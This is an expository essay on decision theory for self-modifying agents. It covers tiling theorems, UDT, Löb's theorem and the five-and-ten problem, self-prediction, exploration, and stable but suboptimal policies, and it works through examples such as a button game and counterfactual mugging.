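value of modifying ≤ value of leaving free + error in Faith in Joint Argmax + error in Action Coordination + error in Knowledge of Decision Procedure

With utility on a scale from 0 to 1, the last two errors depend only on the probability the agent gives to the assumption failing. If it puts the chance of a coordination failure at 2% under each of the two descriptions of its later action, the error in Action Coordination is at most 0.04. The errors add rather than multiply, so an agent that is nearly right about each assumption has at most a small incentive to interfere with itself.

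To show that the error in Faith in Joint Argmax shrinks with experience, the note uses the theory of learning in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). That paper objects that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can do every relevant computation. Its *boundedly rational inductive agent* faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses, which are simple programs that recommend options and promise rewards. If a hypothesis promises a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it unless past rewards have fallen short of what it promised. The agent's estimates also must not exceed its actual rewards in the long run.

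In a repeated button game, one hypothesis might recommend pressing green twice and predict earnings of at least $9.99 a round. The agent earns $10 whenever it tests this hypothesis, so the prediction is correct and the agent must come to expect at least $9.99. But it can't go on expecting more than it earns, so it must earn close to $10 a round by pressing green twice in nearly every round. The note uses this argument to prove that the average gap in earnings between the best pair of actions and the pair the agent chooses goes to zero.

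Like the caterer with her two hundred dinners, this agent relies on results and doesn't have to predict its later self's opinions. But the theorem only covers averages. An agent that made a mistake on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would satisfy it. If each mistake cost $10, the agent would lose an average of $1 a round over the first 100 rounds and 10 cents a round over the first 10,000, even though it would never stop making mistakes. On any given round, it might still have good reason to fix its later choice in advance.

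The theorem also avoids part of the problem by having the agent choose both actions of a pair from one table of estimates, which is close to what UDT 1.1 does. An agent that chooses one action at a time still has to satisfy Action Coordination, and the note needs further assumptions for that.

### When the better action is bad news

The note makes two assumptions about the decision problem. One is that a single present action is best whatever the agent does later. The other is *branch independence*, which means that the agent learns nothing about its later action from its present one.

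An example from the note shows why the agent needs branch independence. The names of the actions here are added for clarity.

| | Later action X | Later action Y |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B by 0.1 whether the agent later does X or Y. But suppose the agent believes that if it does A now, it will do Y later, and if it does B now, it will do X later. A is then worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8, so UDT 1.0 chooses B. The best pair is A followed by X, which is worth 0.9, so the agent prefers to modify itself if that lets it do A now and fix X as its later choice.

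With branch independence, the chance of X is the same whichever action the agent takes now. If that chance is p, A is worth 0.2 + 0.7p and B is worth 0.1 + 0.7p, so A is always better.

These assumptions exclude the cases in which committing to a worse choice is attractive. Neither the caterer nor the agent in the button game has a present action that is best whatever comes later. Branch independence is also doubtful whenever one choice is evidence about another, as when the same program makes both.

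The note also has a version without branch independence. It requires only that the agent's actual present action be the best one whichever later action follows it. The button game fails this requirement too. An agent can check the requirement against its own estimates, but the guarantee covers only situations that pass, and the best outcome may lie outside them.

The agent can drop both assumptions if it explores. It commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but on a shrinking share of rounds. In the button game, it might try the four pairs in turn on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and on all other rounds use the pair with the best record so far. It then measures each pair's reward directly, so it doesn't have to guess what one press implies about the other.

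The agent can learn what a self-modification is worth without carrying it out, which is useful because it might not be able to undo a real one. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, pressing red and forcing a second red is worth the same as pressing red twice, which the agent has already tried.

The method works only if the same problem keeps recurring with the same average payoffs, and the note says that an agent with a single decision can't use it. The agent must also follow a schedule set in advance at both moments. It learns to leave its later choices free by fixing some of them, which it does less often over time. Exploration invalidated Appel's proof because that proof has to hold at every step, but here the exploring rounds become too rare to affect the average.

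### Sending a message to the later self

An agent that faces a problem only once has no record to learn from, but its earlier self may be able to leave its later self a message. In his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (2025) traces this idea to a talk on tiling he gave at a conference at Carnegie Mellon. Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. Demski soon felt sure that some proof along these lines should work, but his first informal sketch was wrong, and he threw out several drafts of a formal version. His manuscript, *Communication & Trust*, is dated 16 September 2025.

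A message might help in the button game. Suppose the agent can leave itself a slip of paper before the experimenter erases its memory. It presses green and writes "I pressed green". Its later self will press green if it gives the note more than a one-in-three chance of being true. If the first agent-moment knows that its later self will trust the note that much, it can count on getting $10, whereas fixing red would earn only $5.

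The message also leaves the later self free to do something else. If the experimenter announced on the second turn that a second green press would now earn nothing, the later self could take that into account, but an agent that had rewritten itself to press green could not.

The first agent-moment has no motive to lie to its later self, since both want the same money, but they can still fail to communicate. If the later self expects the slip to be a random scribble, it will ignore it, and a first agent-moment that expects to be ignored has no reason to write anything true. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. An agent that thinks it may be in one is as unsure of its later press as it was without the slip, and may fix red after all.

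A message can contain only what the earlier self already knows. A caterer can write down which wine she ordered, but in a problem with thousands of possible actions, the earlier self may not have worked out which later action would be best. *Tiling Without Omniscience* suggests that the earlier self could tell its successor which claims matter to the decision and pass on a commitment to estimate them well, rather than send a prediction or an instruction. The note suggests this for successors that run their own logical inductor, whose prices may differ from the earlier self's, but it has no theorem for that case.

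## Can an agent know its own choice before it chooses?

The preference for a known choice depends only on one agent-moment knowing what another will do. If the caterer knew tonight that she would buy fish tomorrow, she could order white wine and wouldn't need the butcher. She wouldn't also need to know, while comparing the fish with the lamb at the market, which she was about to pick. Knowing the outcome of a decision while still making it causes separate problems.

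A person can predict an action without having decided on it. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts. They promise not to make you do anything out of character, and they tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict the walk. If you had decided to walk, you would also have a view about what you will do at lunchtime, but it would rest on your reasons for walking instead of on evidence.

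The two kinds of self-knowledge are harder to separate in a program, because an agent that can work out its later choice by studying its own code can often work out its current choice the same way.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, show how this can go wrong. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own code and the rules of its world, which pays it whatever it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form:

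if I take the $5, I get x; and if I take the $10, I get y

Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 searches for a proof that if it takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, but if it searches long enough, it always takes the $5.

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. The troublesome statement here is:

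P: if I take the $5, I get $5; and if I take the $10, I get $0

Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, because the $5 bill pays $5. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent can prove this by going through the same argument. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, and it takes the $5.

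Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical mistake, and the agent can't escape by thinking for longer.

The agent's code favours the $5 a little, since the agent takes the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two bills pay and take the better one. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 here, because it is easy to prove what each bill pays. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated enough world the agent would find a spurious one first.

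Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it won't take the $10, both of those probabilities are zero, so the division is undefined. UDT 1.0 relies on these conditional expectations, so an agent that already knows it will press red has no defined value for pressing green.

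People don't get stuck like this. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may conclude something absurd when she imagines taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still takes the $10. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, so the agent loses money.

### Keeping the agent uncertain

The usual fix is to keep the agent uncertain of its action until it acts, but a little doubt is often not enough. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the right path is worth 10 to a working agent and the left path is worth 5, but a damaged agent gets 0 on either. The agent values going right at 0 because it treats going right as evidence that it is damaged. A working agent therefore goes left and gets 5 when it could have gotten 10, even though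 all its probabilities are well defined.

A stronger fix is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes every action some small share of the time, much as it did to learn the repeated button game. But here the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. An agent that became sure of taking the $5 would then take the $10 and learn what that pays.

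This rule also makes the agent's later choices slightly less predictable to its earlier self. In the button game, suppose the later self has a 2% chance of exploring and otherwise presses green. Leaving the choice open is then worth $9.80. The earlier self still has no reason to commit to red for $5, but it would if two red presses paid $9.90.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might profit from a single unpredictable theft, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would dismiss it as a one-off, but the interviewer wouldn't hire someone with a settled willingness to steal. An agent that learned about stealing only from its rare experiments would therefore overestimate the value of stealing regularly.

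The agent may also hear a prediction from somebody else. If it always does the opposite of what it hears, nobody can tell it an accurate prediction. If it sometimes does what it hears, a predictor can steer it by choosing which accurate prediction to announce. In the button game, a predictor might tell the agent before each press that it will press red both times. Red is the best response to a red press, so an agent that believes the prediction presses red twice and gets $5. If the predictor had announced two green presses instead, the agent would have pressed green twice and got $10. But the agent can also choose how it responds to predictions. If it is set up to press green whatever it hears, an accurate predictor can't announce red.

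### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Some philosophers think that no rational agent could be in the position of the agent with the two bills, because predicting a choice is incompatible with making it. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended, she gives them no probabilities at all. Epsilon-exploration in effect makes a machine conform to the weak thesis, because it gives every option some chance of being chosen.

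Most defenders apply the thesis only to the choice a person is making now. Levi sees no obstacle to assigning probabilities to choices one will face later. So even if the strong thesis is true, the caterer can think tonight that she is 60% likely to buy fish, and she still has the same reason to phone the butcher.

Spohn treats a probability as a willingness to bet. If you are equally ready to buy or sell, for 45, a bet that pays 100 if it rains, then your probability of rain is 45%. Suppose the caterer is at the market, where she values buying lamb at 8 and buying fish at 5, and somebody offers her bets that she will buy fish. One bet costs 9 and pays 10. Winning it would raise the value of buying fish to only 6, so she refuses the bet and buys lamb. Another bet costs 90 and pays 100. Winning it would raise the value of buying fish to 15, so she accepts the bet and buys fish. Both bets cost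 90% of what they pay, yet she refuses one and accepts the other. Her decision depends only on the net gain, so she has no betting rate for buying fish and, on this view of probability, no probability for it either.

In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, the argument assumes that the caterer is certain she will take the option with the highest expected utility. This is much the same belief as Knowledge of Decision Procedure in the proof for UDT 1.0. Spohn's deliberator therefore knows that she will choose the best option by this measure, but not which option that is.

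Spohn and Levi also argue that such probabilities would be useless. The caterer chooses by comparing the two dinners, and the chance that she will pick fish doesn't enter into the comparison.

Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. He notes that one can resist the betting argument by denying that every probability must show up in a person's bets. The philosopher James M. Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), also objects that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. A large bet on fish gives the caterer a new reason to buy fish, so her response can't reveal how likely she thought she was to buy it before the bet was offered. Levi was not persuaded, and answered Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

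Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* adds further objections, several of them about choosing a wine for dinner. A diner may have a probability for ordering red before she starts deliberating and again once she has decided. On the strong thesis, she must lose the first probability when she starts deliberating, although she has learned nothing that would explain the loss, and gain the second when she stops. She can also compare how likely her options are while she deliberates. She is surely more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

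His most relevant objection here is that if you can't assign a probability to your present choice, you can't assign one to some other events either. Suppose you are deciding between pizza and Chinese food tonight and are sure that you will choose the same way next Tuesday. Any probability you give to pizza next Tuesday is then also your probability for pizza tonight, so the strong thesis rules out both. Similarly, in the button game, an agent that is sure its two presses will match can't give a later green press a 70% chance without giving a green press now the same chance.

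Weaker links can have the same effect. Rabinowicz points out that if an agent knows how likely each of two events is given the other, and given the other's absence, this can determine how likely each event is by itself. Suppose a later green press is 80% likely if the first press is green and 40% likely if it is red. Suppose also that the agent, on learning of a later green press, would think the first press equally likely to have been green or red. The chance of a green first press must then be one in three. UDT 1.0 can avoid this result because it needs only the first two figures, which are the probabilities of a later green press given each first press.

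Rabinowicz also describes a milder reading of the thesis, on which the part of the mind that forms beliefs can predict the choice as long as the part that chooses doesn't consult the prediction. Vavova, responding to Hájek, similarly presents the thesis as the claim that a deliberator shouldn't take predictions of her own choice into account. The five-and-ten problem gives this version some support. The person who knows she will take the $10 isn't harmed by knowing it, but the formal agent errs because it bases its estimate of the other bill's value on a fact about its own choice.

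Amanda Askell suggests another weaker claim in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). If an agent is free to choose, we can't always predict its action, even if we have full information about the agent and its situation and it never chooses at random. An agent that does the opposite of whatever prediction it hears is one example, at least when it hears the prediction.

### Can an agent prove that its later self will choose well?

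An agent might hope to prove that its later self will choose well without working out what it will choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this possibility in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Proof is appealing partly because even small risks at each rewrite can add up over many rewrites, and a proof carries no separate risk at each step if its axioms are true.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved the action safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. The agent can prove that the successor will act only on a proof of safety. To approve the successor, it must also prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since they share a proof system, the agent would have to prove that its own system proves only truths, at least about safety.

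Löb's theorem implies that a sound proof system can't prove in advance that everything it proves is true. If an agent could prove, for some action, that a proof of the action's safety would mean the action is safe, then it could prove the action safe. If it could prove this for every action, it would prove all of them safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent can check a proof once it has seen it, but the Vingean principle requires it to approve its successor before seeing the successor's proofs, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

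A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the agent could give its successor a slightly weaker system. But each generation would then have to be weaker than the last, and eventually no weaker system would be left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but said these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. They also left open how a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities should decide. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but, as Demski and colleagues note, he didn't prove that such agents tile.

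Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, describes a simple way around the obstacle for agents that use proofs. A bot is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another bot, whose code it can read, as its successor. Its designer wants it to take the chocolate and to accept many different successors, as long as every bot in every chain of successors also takes the chocolate.

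A bot can't accept a copy of itself if its rule is to accept a successor when there is a proof that the successor is good. Here, "good" means that every chain that starts with the successor keeps taking the chocolate. To accept the copy, the bot would first have to prove that any bot it can prove good really is good, and Löb's theorem rules that out.

Payor redefines a good bot as one that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only when there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. The bot can then easily accept its copy, because the copy takes the chocolate and its own rule requires such a proof for any successor it accepts. The bot now has to show only that there will be a proof each time, not that all future proofs will be correct.

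Someone outside the system who trusts its proofs can conclude that every bot in the chain will take the chocolate. The bot can't draw this conclusion, because it still can't prove that its own system is sound. Payor calls the method brittle and says that someone else proposed it 13 years earlier. The new bot accepts the original one as a successor but rejects a bot that is satisfied with a proof that a proof exists.

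A reader suggested that Payor could require a high probability instead of a proof, as long as the doubt shrinks fast enough from one generation to the next. If the doubt started at 1% and halved with each generation, even an endless chain would have at least a 98% chance of always taking the chocolate. Payor replied that one would then need a reason to trust the probabilities, and mentioned logical inductors as the best approach he knew of.

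The caterer already expects to choose sensibly and still doesn't know which wine to order, so even a complete proof of the caterer's good judgement wouldn't help.

### Agents built to predict themselves

An agent could also predict its own actions from its record, the same way it predicts everything else. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed a theoretical agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and searches through every possible course of action. Neither agent could run on a real computer.

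Self-AIXI replaces most of AIXI's search with self-prediction. It keeps a collection of hypotheses about its own policy, weights them by how well they have predicted its past actions, and uses the weighted mixture to predict its later actions. It then takes the action that would be worth most if those predictions were right. Each action becomes new evidence about its policy, so its predictions gradually come to reflect the improvements it makes.

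This is close to leaving a later choice free and estimating p(b) from experience. Self-AIXI doesn't need to know its present action in advance, and it can evaluate an action it is sure not to take. It treats the environment as a separate system that responds to whatever action it receives, so Self-AIXI never has to divide by the probability of its own action.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap in value between Self-AIXI's policy and AIXI's shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses about the world and its own policy is among its hypotheses about itself. The agent then learns to predict itself accurately, and choosing well one step at a time leads to a nearly optimal policy. Small errors can still add up. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, an average shortfall of 0.01 per step can amount to an overall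 shortfall of 0.1 or somewhat more.

The proof also requires the agent to be what Catt and colleagues call *sensible off-policy*, which roughly means that it must not do much worse after an action it wouldn't normally take than after its usual one. They consider this plausible but haven't proved it for Self-AIXI. This condition concerns the actions the agent doesn't take, which is also where the agent with the two bills goes wrong. The result doesn't cover forgetful agents, because Self-AIXI responds to its whole history.

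In a small set of experiments with practical approximations of both agents, the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops the separation between agent and environment. Its *embedded Bayesian agents* have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions together with what they will observe. An agent's action can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world, especially about other agents that resemble it.

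Such agents reason as evidential decision theory recommends. In the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, two copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. In Dai's problem, the two copies get nothing if they choose alike. Each again expects the other to choose as it does, so neither has a reason to prefer A or B.

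The main assumption is a *grain of truth*, meaning that the true universe, including the agent, is among the agent's hypotheses. This is hard to arrange because the hypotheses must include one that describes an agent with those same hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues do it with *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device. With a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations converge to the true probabilities.

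They also prove that a group of such agents will approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. They define a stricter equilibrium that depends on how similar the agents really are, but the proof covers only the subjective one. Experience corrects an agent's predictions about what it does and sees, but it may not correct a belief about an action the agent never takes. An agent might therefore predict perfectly that it will press red twice, and keep doing so because it wrongly believes that if it pressed green now, it would press red later.

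## Is a policy the agent would not change therefore the best one?

An agent can be content with a policy that isn't the best one. For example, an agent that presses red twice because it is wrong about what would happen if it pressed green may see no reason to change, even though another policy would earn it twice as much.

A policy π is *optimal* under some stated beliefs if no other policy has a higher expected utility by those beliefs:

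E(u | my policy is π) ≥ E(u | my policy is π′) for every policy π′

A policy is *reflectively endorsed* if, whenever the agent could modify itself, no available modification m looks better to it than its best ordinary action:

E(u | now = m) ≤ max over a of E(u | now = a)

Here a ranges over the actions that leave the agent as it is. This is the condition that the tiling theorems establish.

An agent decides whether to endorse its policy by comparing the available modifications with its own estimate of what will happen if it leaves itself alone. It doesn't have to compare complete policies entry by entry, as it would to find an optimal one. So it may endorse a poor policy because it can't make the change that would help, or because it overestimates how well it will choose. It may also reject a good policy because it underestimates its future choices.

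If none of these problems arises, the two definitions agree. If the agent can install any complete policy, installing it brings no reward or penalty of its own, and the agent correctly estimates the value of leaving itself alone, then it will replace any policy that isn't optimal. Any policy it endorses must therefore be optimal.

### A policy that no single agent-moment would change

The essay that describes Dean, whose other title is *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, came out of MATS 9.0, a round of the mentoring programme. It models an agent as a series of agent-moments that share one reward and can see everything the earlier ones did. Each has beliefs about how its successors will act. The agent is *locally rational* if no agent-moment expects a higher total reward from changing its own choice while all the others stay as they are:

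E(reward | history so far, my actual choice) ≥ E(reward | history so far, any other choice)

The essay shows that a locally rational agent can do badly. It describes one such agent as paranoid because the agent doesn't trust itself and keeps to a strict routine to make sure it gets at least some reward.

Suppose an agent of this kind chooses 0, 1 or 2 every day and receives that number as its reward. Each day's reward counts 10% less than the previous day's. The agent's policy is to choose 1 if every earlier choice was 1, and 0 otherwise.

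If it keeps to the rule, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If it chooses 2 today, it gets 2 and then nothing, because every later agent-moment will see the 2 and choose 0. Choosing 0 today earns nothing. So 1 is the best choice today, and the same calculation applies every day. No agent-moment gains by deviating, and each correctly predicts what its successors will do, even though choosing 2 every day would be worth 20.

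Whether the agent endorses this policy depends on how much of it the agent can change at once. Suppose it chooses 2 today and can also set some of the choices that follow to 2, after which the old rule applies and gives 0.

| Days in a row at 2, including today | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 10.4 |
| Every day | 20 |

An agent that can fix only one later choice will not modify itself, since 3.8 is less than 10. It has to fix at least six later choices to do better than its routine. The agent endorses its policy if it can make only small modifications, but rejects it if it can rewrite the whole rule.

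Other definitions of a stable plan test it only against brief changes. In *Who Are I* (2021), a paper on conflict between a person's successive selves, the person can commit to a different strategy for a very short time and expects her later selves to return to the original. The original strategy is an *intra-personal equilibrium* if no such change, at any time or in any situation, raises the value of her plan at a positive rate. She could still prefer a longer change.

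Groups can get stuck in the same way. In a game described in *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, 100 players each choose a number between 30 and 100 in every round, and the average sets the temperature in Celsius for all of them. They choose 99 as long as everyone complies and 100 after anyone deviates. If one player drops to 30 and the other 99 respond with 100, the temperature is 99.3, which is worse than 99. But a commenter on *hell is game theory folk theorems*, the post that introduced the game, noted that two players at 30 would lower it to 98.6, even with the other 98 at 100. Two players acting together can therefore escape, as can seven agent-moments in the example above.

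### Threats that the agent would not carry out

The paranoid agent's routine depends on a threat. It chooses 1 today because it expects to choose 0 forever if it ever chooses 2. But if it did choose 2, then the next day it could either choose 0 and get nothing, or choose 2 again and get 2, even if all its later choices are 0. It therefore has no reason to carry out the threat.

Local rationality doesn't rule this out because it tests only the history that the agent's own choices produce, and that history never includes a 2. Game theorists use a stricter test, *subgame perfection*, which requires every player's choice to be a best response after every possible history, including those that never happen.

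The paranoid agent can't pass the stricter test with any policy worth less than 20. Let V be the lowest total that its policy leads to from any history. After that history, the agent could choose 2, and at worst it would then face another history with a total of V. If choosing 2 must not be an improvement, then:

V ≥ 2 + 0.9V

This gives V ≥ 20, the most the agent can get. So an agent with a full memory and a constant discount rate can't be trapped in a bad routine like this unless it believes in threats that it wouldn't carry out. An agent that forgets can be trapped without any threat. In the button game, pressing red twice is stable because neither agent-moment can see what the other did.

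A policy the agent would not change may also fall short of the best one when its preferences change over time. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), a mathematical paper on agents whose discounting can change with time, proves that a subgame-perfect policy exists under its assumptions. It describes this as a policy that the players could agree on and would never have a reason to abandon, but adds that it isn't always philosophically clear that they should follow it. For example, the collector who follows Strotz's consistent planning and drinks her bottle today has a plan that none of her later selves will abandon, but she would have preferred to wait.

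### Can an identity coordinate the agent-moments?

*Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* suggests that people usually rely on an identity rather than reasoning about their future selves as if they were opponents in a game. A recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because sobriety has become part of who she is, and she expects her later selves to see it the same way. She doesn't calculate how drinking would affect her predictions about herself.

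The essay compares such an identity to a *Schelling fence*, a conspicuous line that people can respect without negotiating about it. Its author conjectures that some kinds of locally rational agent have a shared identity that all their agent-moments can be seen as respecting. The agent-moments could then trust this identity without calculating what they believe about one another. The simplest such identity would be an intention to repeat a fixed sequence of actions, like a daily routine. There is no proof of the conjecture yet, and the essay says that one would need a better account of what the agent-moments believe about each other's beliefs.

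*On Defecting On Yourself* gives an example of why consistency matters. Someone afraid of poisoned food can test each meal with a little effort. If poisoning is rare, she may prefer never testing to always testing. She would most like to test only this meal, but testing it gives her less reason to believe she will stop afterward. According to the essay, only always testing and never testing are stable.

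A reader of *Identities as Schelling Fences* suggested that a consistent picture of oneself also makes planning easier, because it gives an agent a fixed point to plan around, and that agents may therefore face more pressure to be predictable than the game alone implies. The caterer, for example, would find planning easier if she thought of herself as someone who always cooks fish.

But an identity can also keep an agent in a bad pattern. The same essay describes Charlie, who thinks of herself as hard-working. Because she stayed up late last night, she would feel guilty about going to bed early tonight, so she stays up again and is too tired to work well the next day. Each late night fits her idea of herself, but she would get more done if she took one evening off.

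The essay answers the problem of empty threats with the same idea. Subgame perfection assumes that players will reconsider a threat when the time comes to carry it out, yet people do take revenge, and societies do keep punishing, even when it leaves them worse off. The paranoid agent's threat could therefore be credible if deep distrust of itself were part of its identity. This explains how the bad routine could last, but it doesn't make the routine any better, and an agent that respected such an identity more firmly would be less likely to escape the routine. The conjecture is about how agent-moments come to agree, and they can agree on a poor policy.

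### A good choice that the agent can't vouch for

An agent can also override a procedure that would have chosen well. Suppose a chess program has to make a decisive move tomorrow. A win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If left alone, its search routine will find a sacrifice that wins. But the program hasn't run the search yet, and because the routine sometimes recommends sacrifices that don't work, it estimates a 40% chance of a win and a 60% chance of a loss. It can also commit today to a safe move that is certain to draw.

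Leaving the move open is worth 0.4 to the program and committing to a draw is worth 0.5, so it commits to the draw. The winning move follows from the rules of chess, which the program knows. Its old policy was therefore optimal by the beliefs it would have if it worked out all the consequences of those rules, but not by the beliefs it has after limited thinking.

The program hasn't necessarily made a mistake. If routines like this one win only four times in ten in such positions, it will score better on average by taking draws. It did worse this time because it couldn't distinguish this position from the others without doing the search.

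The agent that fixes red in the button game rejects a policy that is optimal even by its present beliefs. It knows that pressing green twice is best, but it doubts that it will.

### When the world punishes a way of deciding

So far, the agent's reward has depended on what it does, but it might also depend on how it decides. Suppose a program will choose between two doors tomorrow, with $10 behind the left door and $4 behind the right. Before it chooses, an inspector reads its code and charges it $7 if it chooses by comparing expected utilities.

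If the program leaves its choice free, it will take the left door and keep $3. If it rewrites itself today to take the right door without comparing anything, it will get the full $4. So it prefers to commit to the worse choice, even though it knows exactly which door it would otherwise take and has nothing to prepare. If it could commit to the left door instead, it would get $10. A harsher inspector could work out which door the program's argmax would select and leave that one empty.

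Such inspectors violate the fairness assumptions in the tiling theorems, because two programs that choose the same door get different rewards. Demski and colleagues say that any tiling theorem seems to need an assumption of this kind, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged. In their view, an environment may fairly punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can choose to walk another way, but not for the details of how it thinks, which Yudkowsky calls its "ritual of cognition".

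One could argue that when a program rewrites itself for the inspector, the fault lies in the test, not in the program's original way of deciding. An opposite inspector could charge $7 to every program that doesn't compare expected utilities, and programs that had rewritten themselves for the first inspector would then lose money. Since some inspector could punish any given way of deciding, losing money to one of them is no evidence that the method is bad.

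The other answer is that an agent should want good results even in a world it considers unfair. If the program will meet this inspector and no others, refusing to rewrite itself costs it $1. It is also odd for an agent to use a method of choosing that would lead it to replace that method. Demski and colleagues treat this as a kind of inconsistency, and they note that ruling it out is a strict standard of rationality. *Causal decision theory*, which rates an act by what it would cause, fails that standard in Newcomb's problem. An agent that follows it takes both boxes, but if it could modify itself before the predictor examined it, it would make itself take only the opaque one.

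Both answers can be right about the inspector. The program does well to rewrite itself, but its need to do so shows only that it has met someone who punishes its method. Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor puts the million in the box for anyone she expects to take only that box. She responds only to what people will do, so her test is fair in the sense of Demski and colleagues, though a causal decision theorist might complain that she rewards irrational people. The agent's wish to modify itself therefore does count against its method.

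The distinction can be hard to apply to people. A friend in hospital may be hurt to learn that you visited her only after comparing the visit with other uses of your afternoon. The visit is the same either way, but she cares how you decided. If many people care about this, people who calculate everything have a good reason to become less calculating with their friends, even if their calculations are correct.

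### Whose beliefs should judge a policy?

A policy is optimal only relative to some set of beliefs, and an agent's beliefs change. Counterfactual mugging, where an agent must be willing to pay $10 on heads in order to receive $100 on tails, shows how much can depend on which ones we use. Let h be the probability of heads before the toss. A policy of paying is then worth:

100 × (1 − h) − 10 × h = 100 − 110h

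This is positive if h is below 10/11, or about 91%. But an agent that has seen the coin land heads and updated on it expects to lose $10 and gain nothing.

| Chance of heads, h | Value of paying, judged before the toss | Value of paying, judged after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$45 | −$10 |
| 0.8 | +$12 | −$10 |
| 10/11 | $0 | −$10 |
| 0.95 | −$4.50 | −$10 |

Economists and game theorists call these two kinds of judgement *ex ante* and *ex post*. As *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* explains, an ex ante optimal strategy is the best one given the agent's uncertainty when it chooses, and an ex post optimal strategy is the one that in fact leaves it better off. With a fair coin, paying is ex ante optimal, but if the coin lands heads, refusing would have been better ex post.

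The agent's attitude to modification changes in the same way. Before a fair toss, an agent that expects to refuse doesn't endorse its habit of updating, and it would spend any amount under $45 on a device that forced it to pay. Once it has seen heads, it no longer endorses the device and would spend any amount under $10 to have it removed. A UDT agent doesn't have this conflict because it keeps using its earlier beliefs, so it pays without a device.

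### The case for deciding by the prior

Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian who cares about all her possible selves. The self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who sees tails can have $100. One objection is that once the coin has landed heads, there is no other self to benefit. A defender of UDT replies that the agent didn't know which self it would be, and that agents who pay are better off on average than those who refuse.

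Keeping to the earlier plan also lets an agent make believable threats and promises. Mutually assured destruction is supposed to prevent an attack by guaranteeing retaliation. But once an attack has happened, retaliating can't prevent it and would make things worse for the agent. An agent that reconsiders then won't retaliate, and an enemy who knows this has less reason not to attack. A UDT agent carries out the threat if committing to it was best beforehand.

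Deciding by the prior doesn't usually mean ignoring what one has learned. To see why, divide the expected utility of doing x into the possible observations o:

E(u | I do x) = sum over o of p(o | I do x) × E(u | I do x, and I observe o)

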